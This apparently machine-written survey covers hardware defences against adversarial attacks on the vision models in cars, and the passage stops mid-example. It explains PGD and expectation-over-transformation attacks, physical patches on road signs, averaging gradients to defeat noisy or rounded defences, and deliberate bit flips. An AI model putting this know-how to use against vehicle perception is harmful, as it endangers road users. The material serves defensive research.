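# Hardware designs for adversarially robust perception in vehicles

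## How a car's perception computer works, and how attacks and faults mislead it

Cars that brake, steer or drive by themselves depend on perception models, which are neural networks that use sensor data to identify objects, lanes and signs and to estimate distances. These models run on accelerators, which are processors or parts of processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Someone can make a model misread a scene by altering what the camera sees, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign. A hardware error can also make a sound model compute a wrong answer from an unaltered image. Most defenses against altered scenes are software. A smaller body of research, much of it from 2020 to 2024, builds protection into the processor, with circuits that detect manipulated images, arithmetic that resists attack, or memory that tolerates errors.

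### One frame, from lens to planner

A camera sensor records raw light intensities and sends them to the car's main chip. An image signal processor, a dedicated circuit on that chip, turns the raw data into an ordinary colour image and writes it to a frame buffer in main memory. *MVP* (Taranco and González, 2026) describes this front end and defines frame latency as the time from the start of sensing to the end of the model's work on that frame. Preprocessing takes little of that time. In *SPARK* (2026), a perception system for autonomous racing, colour reconstruction, brightness scaling and white balance together took about 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

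The accelerator then reads the frame and runs the perception model, which returns objects with positions and class labels. Tracking software links these objects from frame to frame and estimates their speed. Fusion software merges the tracked objects with measurements from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The planner computes a path, and a controller converts the path into throttle, steering and braking.

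*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility and Honda. Its accelerators run the neural networks, while general-purpose cores handle tracking, fusion and coordination. The cameras deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds, and the main processing chain repeats every 100 milliseconds. The planner outputs a path of 50 points covering the next five seconds, which arrives on average 296 milliseconds after the shutter. At 100 km/h, the car moves about 8 metres in that time. The design's latency budget is 350 milliseconds, so a defence that adds a step to this chain can take roughly 54 milliseconds on average, and less on a slow frame.

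Perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, and fusion or path optimisation can amplify a mistake (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*). The Honda computer compares two paths before it acts, one from the modular chain and one from an end-to-end network, but both start from the same perception stage, so the comparison is not an independent check on a manipulated image. Other sensors help with obstacles, since lidar can detect a truck that the camera model has missed. However, they cannot make up for a misread speed limit, because only camera images can be used to recognise signs (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*).

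### Multiplications, memory and rounding

Nearly all the work of a perception model consists of weighted sums. Each output of a layer is

output = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are inputs and the w's are weights, the numbers that training has set. The outputs, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer. A multiply-accumulate unit performs one term of the sum: it multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. An accelerator contains a large array of such units working in parallel. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a standard survey, counts 724 million of these operations for one small image in AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, and 15.5 billion in its successor VGG-16.

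Moving numbers often takes more energy than multiplying them. Every multiply-accumulate operation needs three reads (weight, activation, running total) and one write. If all of these went to DRAM, the large memory outside the processor, AlexNet would need nearly 3,000 million accesses per image. Keeping values in small memories beside the arithmetic units and reusing them can cut that to 61 million in the best case. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites measurements on an older 65-nanometre process, in which one DRAM access used about as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulate operations and one access to on-chip memory used about as much as six. A defence that slightly changes the arithmetic inside the array may therefore add little energy use, while one that fetches the weights of a second model for every frame probably adds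 a lot.

The designer's other main choice is precision, the number of bits used to store a weight or an intermediate value. Developers usually train models with 32-bit floating-point numbers and then convert them to 8-bit integers for the vehicle. The accelerator multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running total of the products in a wider register, commonly 32 bits. It then rescales and rounds the total to 8 bits for the next layer. The accelerator in *Sparse by Command* (2026), tested on simulated driving, uses a 28-bit register for the total.

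That last rounding step differs between chips, and the difference can change a model's predictions. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit image classifier, with identical scaling factors, on several processors. Processors that shared an integer routine gave the same top prediction on all 1,000 test images, but those with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. The 32-bit version agreed on all 1,000 for every pair measured. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because about as many predictions flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the effect. Shin did not test attacked images, but the inputs that flip are presumably those close to the model's decision boundary, where many adversarial inputs also lie. A robustness figure measured on one processor may therefore not hold on another.

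### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual mathematical treatment comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights θ does worse on an image x whose true label is y. Let S be the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

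max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies x + δ. The most common S allows each colour value in the image to change by at most a fixed amount ε. With ε = 8/255, a value on the usual 0–255 scale can shift by up to 8 levels, which people hardly notice.

Trying every δ is out of the question, so attackers follow the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

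1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value, then return to step 2.

In one line, with Π standing for the pull-back in step 4:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

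The older and weaker fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses typical current PGD settings, with a bound of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 iterations. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from experiments on small images and does not prove the conjecture, but it explains why evaluators expect defenses to be tested against at least PGD.

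An attacker at the roadside cannot adjust individual pixels inside a car's camera but can place an adversarial patch in the scene, which is a printed or projected pattern that misleads the model. The attacker may change the patch area drastically while leaving the rest of the image alone, so the bound ε no longer describes the threat. The patch is difficult to design because it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

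Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they named expectation over transformation. At each step the attacker draws random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of scale, shifts in lighting and camera noise, and improves the average result over them:

max E[ log P(target class | t(x′)) ] over altered inputs x′, with a limit on visible change

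In one attack, researchers coloured a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and recognised it correctly in two. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects road versions of such attacks, including a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hides the car from a detector, dirt-like road markings that pull lane detection to the left, and reflective patches that are inconspicuous until headlights hit them at night. Researchers have also tried physical attacks on commercial cars.

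How much the attacker knows matters as much as what they can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may query the model, train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute, hoping the attack also works on the original. A model that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 64% accuracy under black-box attacks transferred from other models, but only 46% under their strongest white-box attack.

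An adaptive attack also takes the defence into account. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), for example, sets traps for black-box attackers who search by querying the model's scores. Its adaptive test lets the attacker occasionally accept a worse candidate to escape a trap. For a protected chip, the equivalent attacker would know the rounding scheme, the detector's threshold and the statistics of any added noise, but not the random values drawn for each frame. A test that uses only attackers unaware of the defence is rather easy to pass.

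### Hiding the gradient, and averaging it back

PGD needs a useful gradient, so a defence can defeat it by spoiling the gradient, without making the model any more robust. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were reported to withstand white-box attack. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and the other partly.

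Two of these mechanisms matter especially for hardware. The first is a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding to a few bits, whose graph is a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. The attacker gets around it by running the real computation forwards, then replacing the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. For rounding, the approximation can often just return its input unchanged.

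The second mechanism is randomness. If a chip adds noise to its arithmetic, every run gives a slightly different gradient, and an attacker who uses a single run may be following mostly noise. Expectation over transformation works here too, with the chip's noise in place of changes in viewpoint. The method rests on the identity

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the same image many times, averages the gradients and takes one step in the resulting direction. With n independent runs, the random part of the averaged gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the systematic part stays. The extra runs take computing time, but the attacker usually does them long before the car comes past. The robustness that remains against this averaged attack is a better estimate of what the noise contributes.

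Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs of masking: one-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones; black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones; an attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images; random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none; or allowing a larger change does not make attacks more successful. Some later researchers took the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is unsafe because the signs do not cover every case. This is a particular problem for defences that inject noise, which include noisy hardware.

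### Adversarial training, the software baseline

The most widely studied defence that does not depend on masking is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack described above. The outer minimum gives the weights that keep the average loss low even after the attack. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights using the altered images. Training then takes several times as much computation, and the model may need to be larger. If its size stays the same, the finished model runs on a standard accelerator with no extra time, energy or circuitry. A special chip therefore has to protect better than adversarial training does, or add to its protection.

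The strongest model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 75.28% after AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a bound of 8/255. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories and is very different from a street scene, but researchers report results on it for many defences. The leaderboard models in the survey date from 2024 or earlier.

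Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel could pair 96 of them with a conventionally trained model of the same or a similar design, and the robust models were on average about 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the surveyed models average 73% on ordinary images and 47% under attack, even though the bound there is only half as large. The protection also covers only changes within S, so training against faint changes spread over the whole image gives no guarantee against a bright sticker.

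### When the hardware makes the mistake

Hardware errors come in three kinds. A transient error is a wrong value that disappears once something overwrites it. A cosmic-ray neutron or a dip in supply voltage can cause one by flipping a bit. The error usually ends with the frame if the bit belongs to an activation, but lasts until the computer reloads the model if the bit belongs to a stored weight. A permanent error comes from a manufacturing defect or from ageing. For example, a multiply-accumulate unit with one output bit stuck at 1 will repeat its fault on every frame it processes. The third kind is an error that an attacker causes deliberately, for example by disturbing the supply voltage or by accessing neighbouring memory rows so often that bits flip. The physical effect may look like a transient error, but the attacker chooses which bits to flip, and a few well-chosen flips in the stored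 weights can do far more harm than the same number at random.

The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on the bit's position. If the lowest bit of a signed 8-bit weight with the value 3 flips, the weight becomes 2, which probably won't noticeably change the model's output. If the highest bit flips, the weight becomes −125.

A defence against manipulated images does not necessarily protect against hardware errors. The inner maximum in the adversarial training formula covers changes to the image x, with the weights θ held fixed. A hardware error leaves x unchanged and alters θ or an intermediate value in the computation, often by far more than any permitted change to a pixel. A detector that inspects incoming images cannot catch this error, because the image is genuine. Similarly, error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair flipped ones, does not protect against a manipulated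 stop sign, because the network's output can be wrong even when the accelerator computes it correctly. Some designs might help with both problems, but showing this requires a separate set of experiments for each.

### Measures and kinds of evidence

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly |
| Robust accuracy | Share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly |
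| Attack success rate | Share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the attack turns into errors |
| False-positive rate | Share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags as manipulated |
| Recall | Share of the real objects in a scene that an object detector finds |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | Summary score for object detectors, combining missed objects and false detections across classes |
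| Latency and throughput | Time from capturing a frame to the result; frames processed per second |
| Energy and area | Joules per frame; silicon that the circuit occupies |

Attack success rate and robust accuracy are easy to confuse. If a model classifies 90% of ordinary images correctly and an attack overturns half of those answers, the attack success rate is 50%, but robust accuracy is 45%. Even a low false-positive rate can cause frequent false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% means one from each camera about every three seconds. An object detector's predicted box counts as correct when it overlaps the true box enough, usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Sali, Meribout and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that recall should come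 first in cars because a missed pedestrian is the worst kind of error. Mean average precision is unrelated to numerical precision, which refers to the number of bits.

The kind of study limits what these numbers can establish. A simulation can show that an idea works in principle and roughly what resources it would need. *DNN-Chip Predictor* (2020), for instance, estimates energy by multiplying the number of operations and memory accesses by the energy assumed for each, so the estimate is only as accurate as those energy figures and the assumed design. A prototype, often on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture), shows that the logic can be built and can keep up with its input, but its speed and power differ from those of a finished chip. Measurements on physical chips capture real rounding, noise and power draw, along with failures that nobody thought to simulate.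 On one vendor's accelerator, Shin saw a classifier's accuracy fall from 75% to 0.5% while the software compiled and ran without reporting an error. Of these methods, only observation of production cars covers the whole system in traffic, including its tracking, other sensors and driver, but it rarely reveals why a car behaved as it did, because manufacturers keep their models and much of their hardware secret.

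## Simulated chips that detect manipulated images

A detector leaves the perception model unchanged and adds a second calculation, which estimates whether someone has manipulated the image. If the detector flags an image, the car's software can discard the model's output. Three research designs move this calculation into the accelerator: DNNGuard and Ptolemy, both from 2020, and GERALT, from 2023. Ptolemy's results come from simulation, while GERALT ran on an FPGA board.

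### Why detection is slow in software

Many detectors need several passes through a neural network for every image. Feature Squeezing, a common method, simplifies the image, runs the classifier again on the simplified copies and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later hardware detector, reports that Feature Squeezing takes four times the time and energy of plain classification.

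Current software defences against patches can add even more delay. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of several with that of a small object detector running alone. A method that finds suspicious regions with a second network and fills them in took 5.6 times as long, and one that tries many masks over the image took 96.6 times as long. The unprotected detector processed 66.9 frames a second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer, or one frame every 15 milliseconds. At that speed, the first method would add about 69 milliseconds per frame, more than the 54 milliseconds that the Honda computer has to spare on average. The second would need about 1.4 seconds per frame.

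Extra arithmetic explains only part of the delay. The basic form of Ptolemy's method adds at most about 30% to the computation on AlexNet, yet Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, found that a pure software version took 15.4 times as long as inference on AlexNet and 50.7 times as long on ResNet50, a much deeper classifier. The method needs the individual products of inputs and weights, which an accelerator normally adds up and discards. Storing them all increases memory use by a factor of 9 to 420, depending on the network. The software then has to sort them, and sorting is harder than multiplication to split across thousands of parallel units. Changing the chip lets a designer capture the products where they are computed and add a small circuit to sort them.

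### A second network on the same chip

To run a separate detection network, a developer could add a second accelerator, which increases cost and chip area, or run both networks in turn on the same accelerator, which is slower. In *DNNGuard* (2020), Wang, Hou and colleagues proposed dividing one accelerator between the two networks while both are running. Their design includes a general-purpose processor core on the same chip for operations that do not suit neural network hardware.

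In *DNNGuard*, the main network and the detection network share the chip's memory. The memory consists of many small banks, which *DNNGuard* groups into buffers for either network as needed. Each bank has status registers that show whether it is empty or full and whether reading or writing has finished. This lets the detection network read the main network's intermediate results as soon as they are complete, without copying them over the system bus.

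Each compute unit can also serve either network. A switch at the unit's input selects which network's weights and activations it receives, and a switch at the output selects where its partial sum goes. Additional routing logic keeps the two networks' data separate. Before the chip runs, a compiler searches for a good way to divide the units and memory for each layer. During operation, a scheduler manages the division and gives the detection network enough resources to finish quickly.

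DNNGuard adds three groups of instructions that an ordinary accelerator lacks, for configuring the hardware, handling data and controlling the order of work. When the detector needs an unusual operation, the accelerator places a request in a queue, the processor core performs the operation and the scheduler receives the result.

In *DNNGuard*, Wang and colleagues based their design on NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design, and a processor core with the open RISC-V instruction set. With six main networks and three detection networks, the design ran on average 1.42 times as fast as existing accelerators. The comparison chip had a large and a small NVDLA side by side, one for each network, with the same total number of compute units and the same amount of on-chip memory. Better data communication improved performance by 32.1%, and flexible allocation improved it by 18.4%. The added management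 circuits used about 9.9% of the power.

Both chips in the comparison run a detector, so the speed-up of 1.42 measures the benefit of sharing hardware. It does not show how much slower a protected car would be than an unprotected one. The architecture also does not make any detector more accurate, so an attacker who can evade a detection network in software can presumably evade the same network on this hardware.

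The successor, sDNNGuard, handles sparse networks, in which many weights are zero and the hardware can skip them. *A Hybrid Sparse-dense Defensive DNN Accelerator Architecture against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip can run a sparse network alongside an ordinary dense one, with the processor core converting data between their storage formats. The reported average speed-up over existing accelerators is again 1.42, but this figure doesn't measure how much the new design gains over the old one.

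### Tracing the neurons behind a prediction

Ptolemy needs no second neural network. Gan and colleagues started from the observation that images of the same class tend to activate similar sets of neurons, the units that compute a network's activations. A manipulated stop sign that the model labels "yield" may produce the right output for a yield sign but arrive at it through unusual neurons. The most accurate version of the method works backwards through the network:

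1. Take the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. List the products of inputs and weights that were added up to give its value, and rank them by size.
3. Keep the smallest set of inputs whose products add up to at least a share θ of that value. These are the important neurons of the layer before.
4. Treat each important neuron in the same way, layer by layer, until the first layer.
5. Record the result as a string of bits, with a 1 for every important neuron and a 0 for every other.

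Gan and colleagues give an example with five inputs, an output of 0.46 and θ = 0.6. The important inputs must together contribute at least 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276. The fourth and fifth inputs have the largest products of value and weight, which add up to 0.3, so the search stops there. Their values are 1.0 and 0.1. The 0.1 input counts because the method ranks inputs by these products, and a small value with a large weight can contribute a lot.

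The string of bits is the image's activation path, P(x). Before the system goes into use, the developer computes such paths for training images that the model classifies correctly and merges them into one class path for each class c:

P_c = P(x₁) OR P(x₂) OR … OR P(xₙ)

A neuron belongs to the class path if it was important for any of these images. After about 100 images, further ones add little. In operation, the chip computes the path of the new image, loads the stored path of the predicted class and calculates a similarity score:

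S = (number of 1s in P(x) AND P_c) / (number of 1s in P(x))

If an image has 1,000 important neurons and 900 of them also belong to the class path, S is 0.9. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses this score to decide whether the image is adversarial. Ptolemy's forest has 100 trees and needs about 2,000 operations for AlexNet. A small microcontroller can perform these operations in microseconds.

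The method depends on class paths being distinct. For ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes on AlexNet, the paths overlapped by 36.2% on average. For the ten CIFAR-10 classes on ResNet18, the overlap was 61.2%, which Gan and colleagues attribute to the greater similarity of those classes. Road signs might be closer to the CIFAR-10 case, since two speed limit signs can differ by only one or two digits, and an attacker who turns one into the other may need to change the path only slightly.

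### What the tracing costs

Ptolemy's low overhead comes from three shortcuts. The first is to trace forwards. The chip picks the important neurons of a layer as soon as that layer is finished, while the compute units are already working on the next one. The second is to compare each partial sum with a fixed threshold and store a single bit, which avoids sorting altogether. The third is to trace only some of the layers. Gan and colleagues simulated four variants, with these costs relative to ordinary inference:

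| Variant | AlexNet, time | AlexNet, energy | ResNet18, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, share of the output | 12.3× | 7.7× | 195.4× |
| Backward, fixed threshold in the first half of the network only | 1.7× | 1.4× | 47.3× |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2× | 1.1× | 3.2× |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02× | 1.16× | 2.1× |

The often-quoted overhead of 2% (the bottom left figure) applies to a network of only eight layers. On ResNet18, the same variant more than doubles the time, because a deeper network with more important neurons requires more tracing than the chip can do while inference runs. If the model is fast, a car might still have time for a doubling, but it would not have time for a 195-fold increase. Tracing fewer layers can greatly reduce the overhead. On AlexNet, the most accurate variant took just 1.1 times as long as ordinary inference when it traced only the last three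 layers, with practically the same accuracy.

These figures come from a simulator that counts clock cycles and uses estimates from a circuit layout in a 15-nanometre process. The simulated accelerator has 400 multiply-accumulate units running at 250 MHz, 1.5 megabytes of on-chip memory, and 16-bit arithmetic. Ptolemy increases the chip's area by 5.2%, mostly by adding memory. In an 8-bit version, closer to what cars use, the time overhead on AlexNet stayed at 2.1%, but the energy overhead rose from 16% to 33%.

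### How well it detects attacks

Gan and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The backward variant with a proportional threshold reached 0.94 on AlexNet, averaged over five standard attacks, and 0.90 on ResNet50. On AlexNet, the backward variants beat EP, an earlier detector based on a similar idea, by up to 0.02. The fast forward variant, which has the 2% overhead, scored 0.03 below EP. On CIFAR-10, every variant beat DeepFense, a design that checks images with redundant networks.

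The false-positive rate depends on where the developer sets the alarm threshold, so it cannot be inferred from an AUC of 0.94 alone. Half of the test images were attacked, while a car may drive for years without encountering one adversarial sign, so a usable threshold would have to be very strict. The protected models were also weak by driving standards, with AlexNet classifying only 55% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Gan and colleagues report that Ptolemy detected every attack on DenseNet, another deep classifier, without a false positive, so results appear to vary widely between networks and test sets.

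They also attacked their own defence. The path contains thresholds and rankings and so has no useful gradient, and they replaced it with a goal that does. The attacker takes a clean image x_t from another class and alters x until its activations z match those of x_t in every layer i:

min over δ of Σᵢ ‖zᵢ(x + δ) − zᵢ(x_t)‖²

If all the activations match, the paths match too. The attacker tries this with five target images from different classes and keeps the best result. Every attack changed the classification with only small visible changes. Ptolemy still detected the altered images, but its accuracy fell as the attacker matched more layers. The strongest attack matched all eight layers of AlexNet.

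This test goes further than most in the field, but it makes the attacker's task harder than necessary. Ptolemy's decision depends on S, and S depends only on which neurons count as important, so an attacker doesn't need to reproduce every activation exactly. A simpler attack could replace the threshold comparisons with smooth approximations, as attackers do with rounding, and increase S directly. Gan and colleagues tried several approximations and found the full match the most effective. They also tried a limited search for images with exactly the right path, but the resulting images no longer resembled the originals, and they left more sophisticated searches to future work. The reported accuracy under adaptive attack is probably an upper estimate.

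### Reusing the detector's work

DNNGuard lets the detector use intermediate results from the main network. *GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) instead lets the main classifier use intermediate results from the detector. Its detector is based on Feature Squeezing, which normally runs the main classifier several times, but it runs three copies of a smaller network instead. The main classifier then skips its own early layers and continues from the smaller network's intermediate results, which a special reuse buffer holds on the chip.

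The two networks were not designed to fit together, so Chen and Ray tested where to connect them. They used a set of 51,839 traffic sign images in 43 classes, with AlexNet as the classifier and SqueezeNet, a compact network, as the detector. Resizing the intermediate data lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 76.6% at best. When they instead changed SqueezeNet's structure so that its output had the right dimensions, the best connection reached 94.7%, slightly above the original accuracy. A pair of ResNet models gave a similar result.

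Most of the computation now happens in the detector, so Chen and Ray gave it 63 of the 64 groups of compute units and left one for classification, so that both stages would take equally long. The FPGA version ran more than three times as fast as an accelerator modelled on Eyeriss, a well-known research chip. As in the DNNGuard comparison, that accelerator was also running detection, so the speedup doesn't show how much adding protection would slow down an unprotected classifier.

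GERALT detected 94.8% of attacked images, half a percentage point more than standard Feature Squeezing. All the attacked images came from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. Such images tend to be just past the boundary, so a little squeezing can move them back. Samavatian and colleagues found Feature Squeezing inadequate against attacks that make the model highly confident in the wrong answer, and GERALT would probably have the same weakness. The shared early layers could create another weakness, since an attacker who corrupts the small network's features also corrupts the classifier's input.

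A detector can also be much smaller than a separate network. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small classifier that examines activations from the layers that adversarial changes disturb most. The paper estimates that, on an accelerator with adjustable precision, the network with this detector was more energy-efficient than the network alone for several proportions of attacked images. Presumably the accelerator saves energy by stopping work on an image once the detector flags it. If so, the saving would almost disappear on the road, where nearly every image is genuine.

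### Watching the power supply

If attacked images activate unusual neurons, they may also change how much power a chip draws, and researchers have recently looked for that signal on physical hardware. In *Towards Functional Safety of Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, Meyers, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2025) built an FPGA circuit that uses power measurements to detect inputs unlike the training data, and it can do so before the model has finished running. Such inputs are not always attacks, but a warning about either might be useful in a car.

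Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, tested manipulated inputs directly on two microcontrollers. They recorded the power the chips drew while processing inputs known to be clean, then used a statistical test to flag inputs that deviated from this baseline. Across 318,400 test inputs, with three small models and three kinds of attack, the method missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. It doesn't need access to the model's weights. But the models were tiny compared with those in a car, and 318,400 frames amount to less than three hours of video from one camera. It is unknown whether attacks would still cause a detectable change in power on a large accelerator that runs several models at once.

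### What driving would add

Going from classifying images to driving is a big step for these designs. Ptolemy begins its trace at the predicted class, and a classifier always predicts one. An object detector proposes many boxes and discards most of them. If a patch makes a stop sign disappear, there is no predicted sign to trace and compare with the stored paths. A designer would have to trace rejected boxes as well, and nobody has simulated the overhead of doing so on this chip. GERALT used traffic sign images already sorted into 43 classes, so it did not test finding a sign in a street scene.

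Ptolemy and GERALT were also tested on digitally altered single images. Patches require different tests, and some software now defends against them on ordinary embedded computers. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) divides each frame into small regions, looks for those with unusual statistics and smooths them out before the perception model runs. It uses general-purpose cores while the graphics processor handles the model, and it recovered up to 77% of model accuracy under strong patch attacks. Manufacturers could install it on existing hardware, so it competes directly with special circuits. In the Honda computer, however, those cores already handle tracking and fusion, so they may have little spare capacity.

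Unlike the three chip designs, the defence by Wu and colleagues uses changes between video frames. It starts when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames. The software then generates up to ten randomly varied object detectors and checks whether any of them still finds the object. Processing takes only 3% longer than with the unprotected detector when nothing suspicious happens. During an attack, it takes about five times as long, and the Jetson processes 13.9 frames a second.

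The researchers also tested the defence with a printed patch on a real stop sign. As the camera approached, the patch hid the sign from the unprotected detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres and in 46% of the rest. With the defence, the patch hid the sign in an average of 5.8% of frames. The defence was less effective in a vehicle security challenge with a different camera and a car travelling at 20 km/h, where it reduced the attack success rate from about 76% to 35% for one patch and from 72% to 34% for another.

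A car also needs a plan for what to do after an alarm. Gan and colleagues suggest that an application can reject the incorrect result. Tracking can probably fill in for one rejected frame, but a car at 20 km/h takes two seconds to cover the 11 metres over which this patch worked, or about 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Rejecting all of them leaves the car without any reading of the sign. Braking at every alarm would avoid that, but each false alarm would then endanger the traffic behind.

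*Improving Fault Tolerance of Computing Systems for Autonomous Machines* (Gan, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes Ptolemy, describes a follow-up network that takes a different approach. Its first layers estimate whether an image is adversarial, and the later layers adjust how they process it, so the system still produces an answer. Wu and colleagues likewise try to recover the missing object. In their driving simulation, a car with this on-demand defence missed no stop signs at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it occasionally missed one when it had too few frames to establish a track before the sign disappeared.

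## Simulated chips that change their arithmetic to resist attack

Other designers have changed the perception model's own arithmetic instead of adding a detector. An attacker tunes an adversarial example to the exact numbers in one computation, so the example may fail on a processor that computes slightly different numbers. An ordinary image usually lies further from the decision boundary and should keep its label. Approximate arithmetic also uses less energy, so designers hoped to gain both robustness and efficiency.

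Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, vary the arithmetic precision at random from one input to the next. Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020), in *Defensive Approximation*, keep the precision fixed but use multipliers that often give wrong products. Both groups simulated their hardware.

### The same weight at 4 and 8 bits

The submission draft of *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) gives the rule for rounding a weight w to k bits:

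wₖ = Sₖ · round(w / Sₖ), where Sₖ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵏ − 1)

Sₖ is the step between neighbouring values. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.30. At 4 bits the step is 2/15, or about 0.133. The weight equals 2.25 steps, which rounds to 2, so the chip computes with 0.267. At 8 bits the step is 2/255. The weight equals 38.25 steps, which rounds to 38, so the chip computes with 0.298. Another weight of 0.35 becomes 0.400 at 4 bits and 0.353 at 8 bits. Switching from 8 to 4 bits therefore shrinks the first weight by about 11% and enlarges the second by about 13%. Activations shift in the same way.

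Fu and colleagues tested whether changing a model's numerical precision disrupts attacks. They created adversarial examples for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, at one precision and ran them at another. The examples fooled the model less often when the two precisions differed by any amount. This held for two training methods and two attacks.

At full precision, the model's robust accuracy was 51.2% after training with seven-step PGD and 47.1% after training with FGSM-RS, a one-step method that takes less computation. The paper's main results list 41.8% for the same network trained with FGSM-RS. The average robust accuracy over all combinations of attack and model precision was higher than these baselines.

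Low precision alone did not help, as robust accuracy fell noticeably when the attack and the model used the same low precision. In their survey *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022) state instead that low-precision models generally resist attack better. However, one of the two studies they cite for this is on Fu and colleagues' list of defences that turned out to rely on gradient masking.

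### Training and running at random precision

The training method extends adversarial training. For each batch of images, the software picks a random precision, by default from 4 to 16 bits, and rounds the weights and activations to it. It then attacks the rounded model with PGD and updates the weights as usual.

The model also keeps separate normalisation statistics for each precision, which are the averages and spreads that a layer uses to rescale its activations. This makes the versions of the model differ more, so attacks transfer less well between them. The rescaling needs no extra circuit because the chip can merge it into numbers already in use.

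In operation, the chip randomly selects a precision for each input, rounds the model to that precision and runs the model once. It doesn't need a second network.

### A multiplier for every precision

Few accelerators handle 5, 6 or 7 bits efficiently. Stripes, an earlier research design, processes numbers bit by bit over several cycles. It can use any precision, but its circuits for shifting and adding partial results must be large enough for the highest precision. Bit Fusion, another earlier design, joins 2-bit multipliers into larger ones and finishes an 8-bit multiplication in one cycle. It supports only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits, so it treats a 5-bit number as an 8-bit one.

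Fu and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their basic unit contains four small bit-by-bit multipliers, each for numbers of up to 4 bits. At 4 bits or below, the four work on separate products. At 6 bits, they share one product by splitting each number into two 3-bit halves. For example, 43 is 5 × 8 + 3 and 26 is 3 × 8 + 2, so

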